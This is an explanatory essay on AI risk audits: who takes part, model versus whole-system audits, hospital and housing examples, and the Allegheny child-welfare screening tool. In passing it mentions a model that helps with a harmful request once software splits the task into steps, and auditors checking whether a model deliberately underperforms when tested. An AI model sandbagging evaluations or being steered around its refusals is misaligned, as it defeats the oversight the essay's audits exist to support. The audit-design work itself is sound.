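# Who must take part in an AI risk audit: product, security and governance staff, affected people and decisionmakers

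## What an AI risk audit is and who can carry one out

An AI risk audit systematically examines an AI system's risks, and the safeguards meant to contain them, against stated criteria. Companies audit their own systems before launch and hire outsiders to audit them. Outsiders also sometimes audit a system uninvited, and the company learns of it from the press. AI auditors took much of their vocabulary from older fields such as accounting, medical devices and aviation. AI auditing is a young practice, and people still disagree about what counts as an audit.

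Suppose an auditor is examining how a housing association handles repairs. Tenants report a problem by typing a message, and a language model labels it urgent or routine. A dispatcher sees the label on a screen and books a plumber or an electrician. Routine jobs can wait four weeks. The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, here a message into a label. The system is the model together with its data feeds, the web form, the dispatcher's screen, the dispatcher and the repair service in which they all work. The firm that trained the model is its developer, and the housing association that uses it is the deployer. Often another company, an integrator, sits between them and builds the product. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between model and system. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains that when an integrator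 embeds a general-purpose model in a product, the result is a general-purpose AI system under the Act.

### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* in May 2026. The guidelines define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which the auditor gathers objective evidence and judges how far it meets a set of criteria. ISO wrote them for management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures, but allows other uses if the auditors have the right competence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI, where the criteria may be technical, organisational, legal or ethical.

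Someone has to decide what an audit covers. An audit of the housing association's model covers only the label the model produces, while an audit of the system also covers the screen, the dispatcher and the date the plumber arrived. The auditor compares the findings with criteria, which are requirements set by a statute, a contract, a technical standard, or the association's own promise to attend every heating failure within a day. Without criteria, an auditor can describe the repair service but has no basis for calling any part of it a failure.

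Evidence is any verifiable information that bears on the criteria, such as message logs, repair dates, the labels that a set of test messages received, or a dispatcher's account of a busy Monday. Aerospace auditors also require evidence to come from the same level as the requirement, a condition that Davis and colleagues would like to see in AI. For example, a model's accuracy score is not enough to verify a promise about the whole repair service, which needs evidence from the whole service.

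A finding is the result of the comparison. The auditor might find that heating failures reported in Polish waited nine days, which breaks the one-day promise. The auditor then draws a conclusion about the system from all the findings.

An AI risk audit also examines controls, the procedures meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes between checking whether a control is well designed and checking whether it works in practice. If a supervisor is supposed to reread every routine message that mentions gas, the auditor asks whether rereading would catch a mislabelled leak and whether the supervisor reread those messages in August.

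The recipient is whoever gets the report and can act on it. This need not be the person who ordered the audit, whom ISO calls the audit client. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect the full text to go to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, with a summary or redacted version for everyone else. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that an audit only produces information. Accountability depends on what other people do with it.

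### Benchmarks, red teaming and impact assessments

Several neighbouring exercises produce material that an auditor can use, and they are easy to confuse with the audit itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) object that benchmarks give a narrow view of how a system behaves in use, and that companies can engineer their products to score well, which they compare to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Even an honest score doesn't show whether that score is good enough for the setting where the system will be used. Owotogbe and colleagues use an image classifier to explain how a test differs from an audit. A test adds a specified amount of visual noise to the images and measures whether accuracy stays above a specified minimum. An audit uses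 that result, along with logs, documents and monitoring data, to assess whether the combined evidence supports the claim that the classifier is robust, and under which conditions.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. If a red team gets the housing association's model to mark a gas leak as routine, that proves the failure can happen, but not how often it affects tenants or whether the supervisor would have caught it.

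In an impact assessment, the association's staff forecast who the system might affect, in what way and how badly, before they switch it on. An audit may also take place before launch, but the auditor compares the system and its safeguards with criteria. The auditor may also check the impact assessment itself, to see whether anyone foresaw the Polish messages and did anything about them.

### From outside tests to an internal process

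AI auditing began with outsiders looking for discrimination. The author note in the bookseller Allstora's listing for *Auditing AI* (MIT Press, 2026) dates the term "algorithm audit" to 2014 and credits it to members of the Marquand House Collective, which wrote the book. The collective is a group of eleven specialists in computing, law, policy, social science and journalism.

The best-known early case is from 2016, when reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to score how likely a defendant was to reoffend. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) still uses it as its opening example of an AI audit. ProPublica compared false positives, meaning people the tool rated as risky who did not go on to reoffend, and found a disparity that disadvantaged Black defendants. The tool's developer answered that the scores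 were calibrated across groups, so a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that two analyses of the same data can lead to opposite verdicts when nobody has settled the criteria first. More testing of the model would not have ended the dispute, because it was about values as much as statistics.

Two years later, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial analysis products from outside the companies and found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Gebru then worked with Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them at Google, on *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They argued that outside audits tended to come after a system had already harmed people, and that outside auditors could see only the system's outputs. They proposed a five-stage internal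 audit that runs alongside product development.

In the scoping stage, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm, and they write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. In the mapping stage, they record who built what, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis. This method from safety engineering lists foreseeable failures so that designers can deal with them in advance. Next, the auditors collect the documents that the product team should have kept, such as descriptions of the training data, and note what is missing. In the testing stage, they try to provoke the failures on their list and rank each risk by likelihood and severity. Finally, in the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's declared principles and work out with the engineers what to fix.

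Raji and colleagues apply their audit process to two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the sitter smiles, and the audit ends with advice to train on more varied faces and let customers opt in. The other wants a tool that screens families for child abuse, and in that case it may be sensible to stall or cancel the project. Because both clients are fictional, the paper describes a procedure but gives no evidence that it reduces harm. It did extend the audit beyond the model's outputs to the people and decisions behind them.

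### Where the auditor stands

An auditor can work inside the organisation, or outside it with or without its cooperation. This position largely determines what the auditor can see. Owotogbe and colleagues describe black-box access as the ability to send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters and computations. Outside-the-box access covers code, data, documents and the company's own test results. For an audit of safeguards, outside-the-box access often matters more than access to the model's parameters, which can't show, for example, that a supervisor failed to reread messages.

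Internal auditors usually have the most access. Raji and colleagues stress that they can examine training data and unfinished versions of a model, which companies tend to guard as trade secrets, and can intervene before launch. Their findings can lead a company to drop a product. But they share an employer with the people they examine. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside AI companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work, or to sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Even auditors of good character can miss problems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that internal auditors in government agencies may share the blind spots of the teams they review. Outsiders give internal audits little credit, which Verma and colleagues attribute partly to organisations rarely releasing the results. The auditor's independence from the product team also matters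 a great deal. When a product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos prefers to call it an evaluation or an assurance exercise rather than an audit.

An auditor can also be inside one organisation involved in a system and outside another. The housing association's auditor can read every repair record and talk to every dispatcher, but may have only black-box access to the model because another organisation owns it. The developer's auditor can examine the model's internals but may know nothing about the four-week queue. Diakopoulos notes that a full audit may need access to more than one organisation.

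External auditors who work with the company's cooperation see what the company agrees to show them, which can be a great deal. Brundage and colleagues list many possible kinds of access, including model weights, versions of a model with most of its safeguards removed, board minutes, staff interviews and user complaints. A recent example is *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. METR could also draw on material from an earlier review, including five passages absent from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

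Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of any outside assessment that uses non-public information. The company under audit often pays the auditor too, so an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Rules on independence are meant to limit this. A regulator with legal power to demand documents still needs the company to comply, but doesn't depend on its goodwill.

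External auditors who work without the company's cooperation include journalists, academics, campaign groups and ordinary users. They usually have only black-box access and public information. They can still learn a lot through methods Diakopoulos lists, such as dummy accounts that imitate real users, data that real users donate, and reverse engineering. A tenants' union could send the repair service two hundred test messages or collect repair dates from its members. The dates would be better evidence because they record what happened to real people. These auditors face no pressure from an employer, but they mostly arrive after launch, when the harm may already have happened. A company that dislikes the result can also attack the method, which it knows more about than they do. Some auditors fear legal trouble, so Brundage and colleagues want protections for good-faith research. Reporters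 and academics may also have their own reasons to prefer a striking result to a dull one.

An uninvited auditor can often show that harm occurs but can seldom show that a safeguard works, because the records of the safeguard are inside the organisation. Internal auditors can examine the safeguard but struggle to convince anyone outside of their findings. Raji and colleagues therefore treat internal and external audits as complements, and Vadlamani and colleagues add that nobody sees the whole of a complex system from one position.

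### The people whose knowledge an audit draws on

Position is one question and expertise is another. An auditor in any of these positions may lack knowledge that somebody else has.

A machine-learning researcher can measure how often the housing association's model mislabels messages and which kinds it gets wrong. The product manager decides what the system does and how its output appears, for instance whether the dispatcher sees the tenant's own words or only the label. An operator, here the dispatcher, works with that output. A domain expert knows the field. A heating engineer, for example, can tell from a tenant's description of a noise that the boiler needs attention today. A security specialist looks for ways to abuse or break into the system, such as wording a message to jump the queue. Governance staff are responsible for policy, legal compliance, privacy, risk management and internal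 audit. Affected people are all those whose interests the system affects, including the tenant who types the message and a child in the flat who never uses the system. A decisionmaker has authority over the system and can commission an audit, accept a risk, or launch, change or stop the system.

These people can sit on the audit team, give evidence to it or receive its report. ISO also recognises the technical expert, who gives the team specific knowledge, such as knowledge of a language or culture, but does not act as an auditor. A Polish-speaking tenant could serve as one. The product manager's knowledge is just as necessary, but the product manager should not judge the product. In 2020, Raji and colleagues called it essential to include independent domain experts and marginalised groups in the ethical review at the start of an audit.

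Operators and decisionmakers are easy to confuse because both make decisions. The dispatcher is an operator, who uses the system's output to decide how to respond to each message. If the system labels "there is a funny smell in the kitchen" as routine, the dispatcher can ignore the label and send someone at once, but this doesn't change how the system labels the next tenant's message. The director of housing can have the labels changed, add a second check or switch the model off, but may not have read a tenant's message in years. In a small organisation one person may do both jobs, like a doctor who buys a note-taking tool for the practice and then uses it. In most places they are different people. Raji and colleagues urge auditors to identify those who can drive a response to the findings, because audit results are often ambiguous and somebody with authority has to decide what to do about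 them.

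## What an audit of the model alone leaves out

Many audits test only the model. But safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system, which emerges from the way its technical, human and organisational parts interact. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) apply this view to AI in *Measuring What Matters*, and point out that people can come to harm even when every part works as intended.

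Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed shortly after take-off in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues trace the crashes largely to failures of integration, or how parts fit together. The updated control software went into service without adequate review, and the pilots had no training in countering the resulting errors. Separate inspectors might have passed the software against its specification and the pilots against the training rules of the day without seeing the danger.

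If harm depends on how the parts of a system interact, testing one part cannot show whether the system is safe. A model's test set is a file of inputs with known answers, which for the housing association's repair service are tenants' messages and their correct labels. The test leaves out the dispatcher and the four-week queue, so the model would get the same score even if the dispatcher stopped reading the labels.

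Testing the other parts takes knowledge and access that a specialist in one part usually lacks. A machine-learning researcher may not know how long an elderly tenant can safely go without heating, and a heating engineer can't test the model. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of a radiology tool for which a radiologist and a data scientist had to spend hours together reading every case where the AI had failed. The radiologist could judge whether a missed shadow mattered to the patient, and the data scientist could look for why the model missed it.

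This argument shows that a narrow audit cannot find certain faults, but not that a broad audit will find them or that tests of single parts are useless. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) repeats a distinction from earlier work between tests of the whole system, which reveal the harm, and tests of components, which help to find its root cause. For example, repair records can show that heating failures reported in Polish waited nine days, and a test of the model can then show whether the label caused the delay.

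### Abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part, or a simplified version of the whole, and draws a conclusion about the whole, even if the auditor is right about the part. The researchers describe four ways an auditor can go wrong when auditing companies that develop the most capable AI models.

A company may run dozens of models and versions at once, so an auditor who examines the flagship product may miss an internal tool with far wider permissions. A model's behaviour in use also depends on filters, instructions, data sources and monitoring. If staff relax a filter or connect a new tool between the test and the report, the findings may be out of date even though the model is the same. Combining safe components can create new risks, as when a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat helps with it after other software breaks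 the task into a long series of steps. An auditor may also find the public interface well guarded but overlook the servers that store the model. A thief who copies the model from those servers can run it without the interface's safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues add that auditors easily drift towards whatever is easiest to examine, which may not be where the risk is. They want auditors to look at the whole company, including its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. That list suits a developer, but for a deployer such as a housing association or a hospital, the hardware matters less and where the system is used matters much more.

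Davis and colleagues give an example from medicine. A team led by DeGrave set out to audit AI systems that classify skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. By Davis and colleagues' account, the team measured only properties of the models, such as sensitivity, the share of melanomas that a classifier catches. Those measurements may be sound, but calling the work an audit of systems implies that it also covers how the classifiers are used. Sensitivity on a set of photographs doesn't show whether a clinic takes photographs of the same quality, or what a doctor does when they disagree with the classifier.

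### Where the measurements are

Davis and colleagues support their case by citing findings that 57.3% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system. Both figures come from *Measuring What Matters*, for which Rismani, Shelby and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers published between 2011 and 2023. Each measure was meant to show how well an AI system meets an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy.

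The researchers assigned every measure to one or more parts of a system, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Of the 791 measures, 453 (57.3%) assess the model, 337 (42.6%) its output, 201 (25.4%) the interaction between user and output, and 128 (16.2%) the input data. The 3% comes from the 205 measures that the researchers linked to harms to society at large. About 22 of these (10.7%) assess the full system, which is 2.8% of all 791 measures. Fifteen of the 22 concern sustainability, for example a system's total energy consumption, and about seven cover other aspects of the full system.

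Researchers proposed these measures in published papers, and auditors may work differently. A quarter of the measures do look at what happens between the user and the output. But Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users experienced, and only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

### Audits that look further

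Some auditors already look beyond the model. To find them, Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 for documents that mention auditing close to a term for AI. They searched this broadly because hardly anyone in AI uses the phrase "system integration audits". The databases returned 4,182 documents, and the team added 77 from its own collection. After removing duplicates and screening the rest, they kept 58. The search is now two years old, and the literature was growing quickly when it ended. Of the 58 documents, 29.3% were from 2024, more than from any other year.

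The review describes three ways integration can fail. Parts of one AI system can be incompatible, as when software changes the format of a patient's record before it reaches the model. An AI system can be a poor fit for the people who use it, their routines and the rules they follow. Two AI systems can also fail in combination, typically when a company builds another company's general-purpose model into its own specialised product.

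Davis and colleagues also counted who takes part in these audits and where each role typically appears.

| Role | Share of the 58 documents | Where the role typically takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 46.6% | Between components |
| Domain experts | 44.8% | Between system and surroundings |
| End users | 39.7% | Between system and surroundings |
| External vendors | 25.9% | No typical place; they help to supply records |
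| Policymakers | 17.2% | Between AI systems |
| System operators | 13.8% | No typical place |
| Management | 10.3% | Between AI systems |

People's roles in an audit mostly follow from their access and knowledge. Developers have access to the data and the model. Domain experts judge questions such as what a tool may properly be used for. End users report the faults they find, and in some documents they lead the audit. Managers appear in only one document in ten, although they choose the suppliers and decide how much of a supplier's work anyone can check.

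These percentages support few further conclusions. Nearly two-thirds of the documents (65.5%) propose or conceptualise an audit rather than apply an existing method, so many of these people were named in a proposal but did not take part in an actual audit. The team also selected the documents because they look beyond the model, which makes the percentages weak evidence about AI audits in general. Nor do the percentages show whether a mixed team found more faults than a team of machine-learning researchers would have found.

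Even in this selected group, technical performance is still the most commonly assessed quality, at 69.0%. The three qualities specific to integration are rarely assessed. Compatibility (10.3%) is whether the connections between parts work. Completeness (8.6%) is whether a process has everything it needs, or whether an audit covers all the settings in which people use the system. Oversight (6.9%) is whether somebody clearly has the authority to decide. The review found least on failures between AI systems. Developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them seldom examined a chain of systems together, and each side usually assessed its own part.

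### A hospital assistant that passes its test

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic assistant for its emergency department. The assistant reads the record of every patient with chest pain and estimates the probability of a heart attack. When tested on the hospital's archived records, it missed 5 of every 100 heart attacks. The hospital accepted that miss rate because a triage nurse also assesses every patient and decides how urgently each one needs care.

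In March the laboratory installs a new analyser for troponin, a substance in the blood that indicates damage to heart muscle. The analyser writes its results to a new field in the patient's record, but the assistant's interface still reads the old field, which is now blank. In the archived records, a blank usually meant that a doctor saw no reason to order the test, so the model learned to treat a blank as reassuring and now gives low scores to patients with alarming results.

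The engineer who maintains the interface could have seen the share of blank fields jump overnight. The laboratory staff knew about the new field, but nobody had told them what the assistant reads. A doctor with both screens open might have noticed a troponin result on one and none on the other. A researcher who reran the accuracy test would have missed the problem, because the archived records still use the old field.

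Real systems fail in similar ways. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* (2025) reports that 43% of initial attempts to deploy AI tools failed because scanners from different manufacturers label their images differently. This figure is rough, since it is second-hand and the account draws on only seven published implementation studies.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides better evidence from four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation. The models and their thresholds stayed the same during the study, but all four systems performed worse than they had before launch. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, often declined first. The decline was more closely associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs and late data gave early warning, long before the records needed to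 check the predictions arrived. An observational study of four systems can't prove what caused the decline, but interface engineers see warning signs like these every day, and an accuracy test on archived data doesn't cover them.

*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* (2026) recommends reassessing a performance claim whenever someone changes an input mapping, the rule that matches fields in the record to the model's inputs. Such a reassessment would have caught the blank fields, provided somebody realised that a new analyser in the laboratory required a new mapping in the emergency department.

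The hospital repairs the interface. During a crowded winter afterwards, the nurses start to open the assistant's score before they examine the patient. Patients with low scores go straight to the waiting room.

Under the old routine, a heart attack went unnoticed only if the assistant and the nurse both missed it. If the assistant misses 5 in 100, a nurse working alone misses 10 in 100, and their mistakes are independent, they both miss 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of all heart attacks, or 1 in 200. Once the nurses rely on the score, all 5 in 100 that the assistant misses go unnoticed, which is ten times as many, even though the model is as accurate as before. The true increase would probably be smaller, because the nurse and the assistant tend to make mistakes on the same unusual patients.

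The nurses know that they open the score before starting their notes, though they may not think of it as a fault. A senior nurse could have seen this by standing at the desk for an hour, and a product manager could have found it in the logs' time stamps. The patient in the waiting room whose chest still hurts also has some evidence of the problem.

According to *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), when clinical AI tools fail, the cause is often the clinical environment rather than the algorithm. Whether a tool fits the work depends on who receives its output, when it arrives, what that person should do in response and whether they have time to do it.

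Experiments with people show why an auditor can't work this out from the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), members of the public tried to identify the medical condition in a scenario. Those without a language model had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than those who used one. Testing the models alone could not have produced that comparison. The size of the effect may not carry over to nurses with a newer tool, because the participants were not nurses and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old.

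Testing the whole system in use can also be reassuring. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had help from a language model and for 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Reviewers found no sign that the tool was unsafe. Its benefit, if any, is probably modest, which would also matter to a manager deciding whether to buy it.

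Later the hospital adds a language model from another supplier to condense family doctors' letters into a short medical history, which the diagnostic assistant reads. One letter says that a patient had a heart attack in 2019 and that the patient's brother had one in 2021. The summary wrongly lists both under family history, and the assistant therefore underestimates the patient's risk.

Each supplier had tested its own product and could show a good score, but neither had tested the two together. The hospital's purchasing manager knew that one product now uses the other's output and could have required a joint test. A cardiologist who compared a few dozen summaries with the original letters might have found the pattern of mistakes. The patient could have spotted the mistake in their own summary immediately, but patients aren't shown the summaries.

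*Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models* (2025) describes a related risk. A language model sorted clinical terms into categories and agreed closely with experienced clinicians, but its errors could still pass into any prediction model that relies on the categories. Consistent errors may do more damage than random ones. The summaries could therefore score well on average even if the language model makes the same mistake every time a letter mentions a brother.

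Contracts with outside suppliers may prevent an auditor from tracing such an error to its source. Davis and colleagues mention an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where reliance on outside partners for training data and models limited what both the auditors and the company could examine.

### An audit in three parts

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed dividing the work into three audits that inform one another. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extended the plan to systems that produce images, audio or code as well as text.

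The model audit takes place after the initial training and before release. Auditors test how well the model performs, how it handles unexpected inputs and how easily someone could extract private information from it. They also review the training data. They need the same access as the model's developer, but they don't need to see how the company operates.

The application audit covers a product built on the model. Auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and matches the uses the model's developer intended. Then, regardless of intent, they study how the product affects users, other people and the environment, both before launch and continuously afterwards.

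The governance audit covers the company that develops the model. Auditors review how the company manages quality, document how it built the model and establish who is responsible for what. This audit requires the most access, including to staff, documents and premises.

The three audits depend on one another. In the hospital example, a model audit might show that the language model confuses relatives with patients. An application audit would check whether the hospital's suppliers had allowed for that weakness. Records of actual mistakes would go back to the developer, and a governance audit would check that the developer has a procedure for using them. Mökander and colleagues note that the three audits require different skills. Governance audits need people who understand how companies work and can talk to them, model audits are highly technical, and application audits usually need expertise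 in the field. One organisation may not have all these skills, so different auditors can do different parts.

The plan's governance audit examines the developer of the model, which leaves a gap that matters for a deployer. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits of the organisations that develop applications as well, but left them out to keep the plan feasible. A hospital that only buys and uses the products is even further removed from the model's developer, yet the hospital was responsible for the new analyser, the habits at the triage desk and the decision to connect two products. Mökander and colleagues also think that ordinary access to the application, enough to send inputs and read outputs, will usually be sufficient for an application audit, but an auditor with only that access would never see the triage desk. They do recommend studying how people experience the application,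 and in this hospital that would have been the most useful part of the audit.

### Risks that lie in the model itself

A critic can accept the hospital case and still object to broad audits, because some of the most severe risks come from what a model can do, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Testing for these capabilities takes specialists. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. Even at the lowest, auditors run private tests for dangerous capabilities. At the second, they also examine the model's internals to investigate whether it deliberately underperforms when tested. A triage nurse can't help with this work, and if the budget is fixed, interviewing nurses leaves less time for it.

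A broad team that includes the people who know the system best can also blur responsibility and weaken the audit's independence. Davis and colleagues found that 65.5% of the documents they studied divide the work of auditing among several roles, three on average, and often leave unclear who leads and who answers for the result. Most of the people involved are neither external nor independent, and the researchers warn that the auditor in effect becomes the auditee.

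Some questions do belong to specialists. Mökander and colleagues accept that the developer can best manage certain risks early on, such as those from the sourcing of training data, which a hospital using the model could not control. The possibility of theft also supports involving specialists. A stolen model comes without the filters and monitoring around it, so what it can do matters more than anything the product team built.

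The risk a company runs depends on more than whether its model has a dangerous capability. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls around a model can keep the risk low even when the model has worrying abilities, and that a model that behaves well in a simple test can do harm as part of a larger system. An audit therefore needs people to examine those controls, including by attacking the system as a whole, and to find out who can access the servers. The specialists who measure the capability may not be the right people for either job.

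A broad audit doesn't require everyone to work on everything. Brundage and colleagues describe a lead auditor who brings in subcontractors with different skills. A small technical team can still run the capability tests, and nurses and lawyers don't need to approve its findings. The budget is still limited, and how to divide it depends on the system. For a developer about to release a very capable general-purpose model, deep technical tests deserve a large share. The hospital's assistant only estimates the probability of a heart attack, and an auditor with one week to spend on it would learn more by visiting the triage desk and reading the interface logs than by repeating the accuracy test.

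## Product staff, operators and domain experts: how the system is used in practice

Product staff, meaning product managers and designers, know a system's defaults and thresholds and what changed in each release. They also hold the usage data and complaints. Suppose the product manager of the housing association's repair service tells an auditor that the service labels a message routine whenever the model is unsure, because an early version sent out too many emergency plumbers. With this default, a mistake is more likely to leave a tenant waiting for an urgent repair than to send out a plumber unnecessarily. The auditor can compare complaints from before and after the release that introduced it. If complaints about late heating repairs doubled in the month of the release, the auditor knows when the problem began and its likely cause, and someone can reverse the change.

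The dispatcher knows what happens after the label appears on the screen. The auditor can pick a real message from last month and ask the dispatcher to handle it again, screen by screen, explaining what they looked at and what they ignored. People tend to describe the official procedure when asked, so it is also worth spending a day in the office. An observer might see that the dispatcher keeps a paper list of tenants with newborn babies and books them first, whatever the label. The list protects those tenants, but only while the dispatcher is at work, so the auditor should report that the association depends on it.

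A domain expert judges which errors matter. If the model mislabels 40 messages in a thousand and 37 of them are about dripping taps, a heating engineer might concentrate on the other three. The vendor, an outside company that supplies the model or another component, knows what data it used for training and what it changed in the last update, neither of which the association can inspect.

### Call screening in Allegheny County

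Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse, but for neglect a call screener recommends whether to send an investigator, and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Before the tool, screeners could look up a family's history in county databases, but they had little guidance on how to use it and never learned what became of the children.

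The tool uses those records to predict the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years, and converts that risk into a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the screen now shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor explicitly agrees not to.

The first version, which the county has since replaced, sometimes displayed the wrong score because a faulty database query returned zeros for some facts about a family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated, correct scores with the scores screeners saw and the actions they took. After exclusions, the data covered 11,802 referrals (reports to the hotline) between January 2015 and December 2017.

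The county investigated about 45% of these referrals both before and after it introduced the tool, but the mix changed. Among referrals that belonged in the high-risk group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Screeners did not always follow the tool. They investigated 66% of all the referrals it flagged as high risk and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Caseworkers later opened a case for more than half of the investigated referrals that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the other investigated referrals.

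De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners caught so many errors because they still had the call and the original records, and because they had learned the job without a score. The result is more reassuring about missed children than about false alarms. Screeners still sent an investigator to more than half of the families the tool had flagged by mistake, although some of those visits may have had other good reasons. The corrected score is only the model's estimate, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong.

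The screeners' experience may not remain a safeguard. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. An auditor visiting a similar hotline today would want to know how many screeners had ever worked without a score.

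### What an override log can show

An override is an operator's decision to depart from what the system recommends. Before reading a log of overrides, an auditor has to check which departures it records. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to drop a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-scoring one. An auditor who read only the approvals would have missed the decisions that corrected low scores, where the screeners did best. A safer method is to compare every decision with the score the operator saw at the time.

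The faulty scores also show why one person can't always interpret the log. Screeners investigated around 30% of the referrals with the lowest displayed scores. An auditor who reviewed those files with a screener might have found families with long histories, but only an engineer could have retrieved the model's inputs and seen that the history had gone in as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have spotted the fault themselves if the tool had displayed its inputs. But they also see a risk that screeners would have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

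A low override rate may mean that a tool is usually right or that nobody checks it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) learned more about the reasons by analysing verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they attributed the conflict to the algorithm relying too much on history and lacking context, and they seldom changed the decision. A log would record some of the middle scores as followed, although caseworkers had not used them.

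Auditors should also ask operators what they think the output means. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites earlier research in which Allegheny's screeners had so little information about the tool that they made a collaborative "game" of working it out. Official descriptions can add to the confusion. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* presents the tool as still in use and describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. The model predicts removal from home, which depends on what the authorities decide as well as on what happens to the child.

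### Choices that an accuracy test does not question

In 2023 Gerchick and colleagues published *The Devil is in the Details*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audit of the tool's design. They used county records from 2010 to 2014 and the version of the model in use in 2021, which the county has also replaced. They treated the design choices as policy decisions and calculated what would have happened under different choices.

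One such choice was to score every child in a household but show the screener a single result, based largely on the highest score. In the team's example, a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5, but the screener sees a high-risk family because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18.

The scale places about 5% of children at each score, so a single child has a 15% chance of scoring 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) that at least one child scored that high. Siblings tend to have similar scores, so the real increase is smaller, but a family is still much more likely to count as high-risk than a single child is. Under the household rule, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households would have received the high-risk label, and differences in the number of children did not explain the gap.

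The developers had generally reported accuracy child by child, so their tests did not cover the result that screeners saw. When the ACLU team measured performance by household, it sometimes found lower accuracy and larger racial differences.

The team also retrained the model without juvenile probation records. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home above one who stayed. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Without the probation records, the AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of affected families labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%. A family with an old probation record therefore has a strong reason to prefer the retrained model, while somebody who looks only at the AUC has little reason to prefer either.

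Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about race from a different comparison. They studied almost 80,000 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the county adopted the tool, it was about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral that involved a Black child than one that involved a White child. Afterwards the gap narrowed by about 3 points. Most of the change was among high-risk referrals, which suggests that the default to investigate caused much of it. Two of the three researchers belonged to the team that built the tool, so others need to check their result. It doesn't contradict the ACLU's, because the ACLU team compared the tool with other possible designs, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared it with screeners working alone. A county needs the ACLU's comparison to decide how to configure a tool, and the comparison with screeners to decide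 whether to have one.

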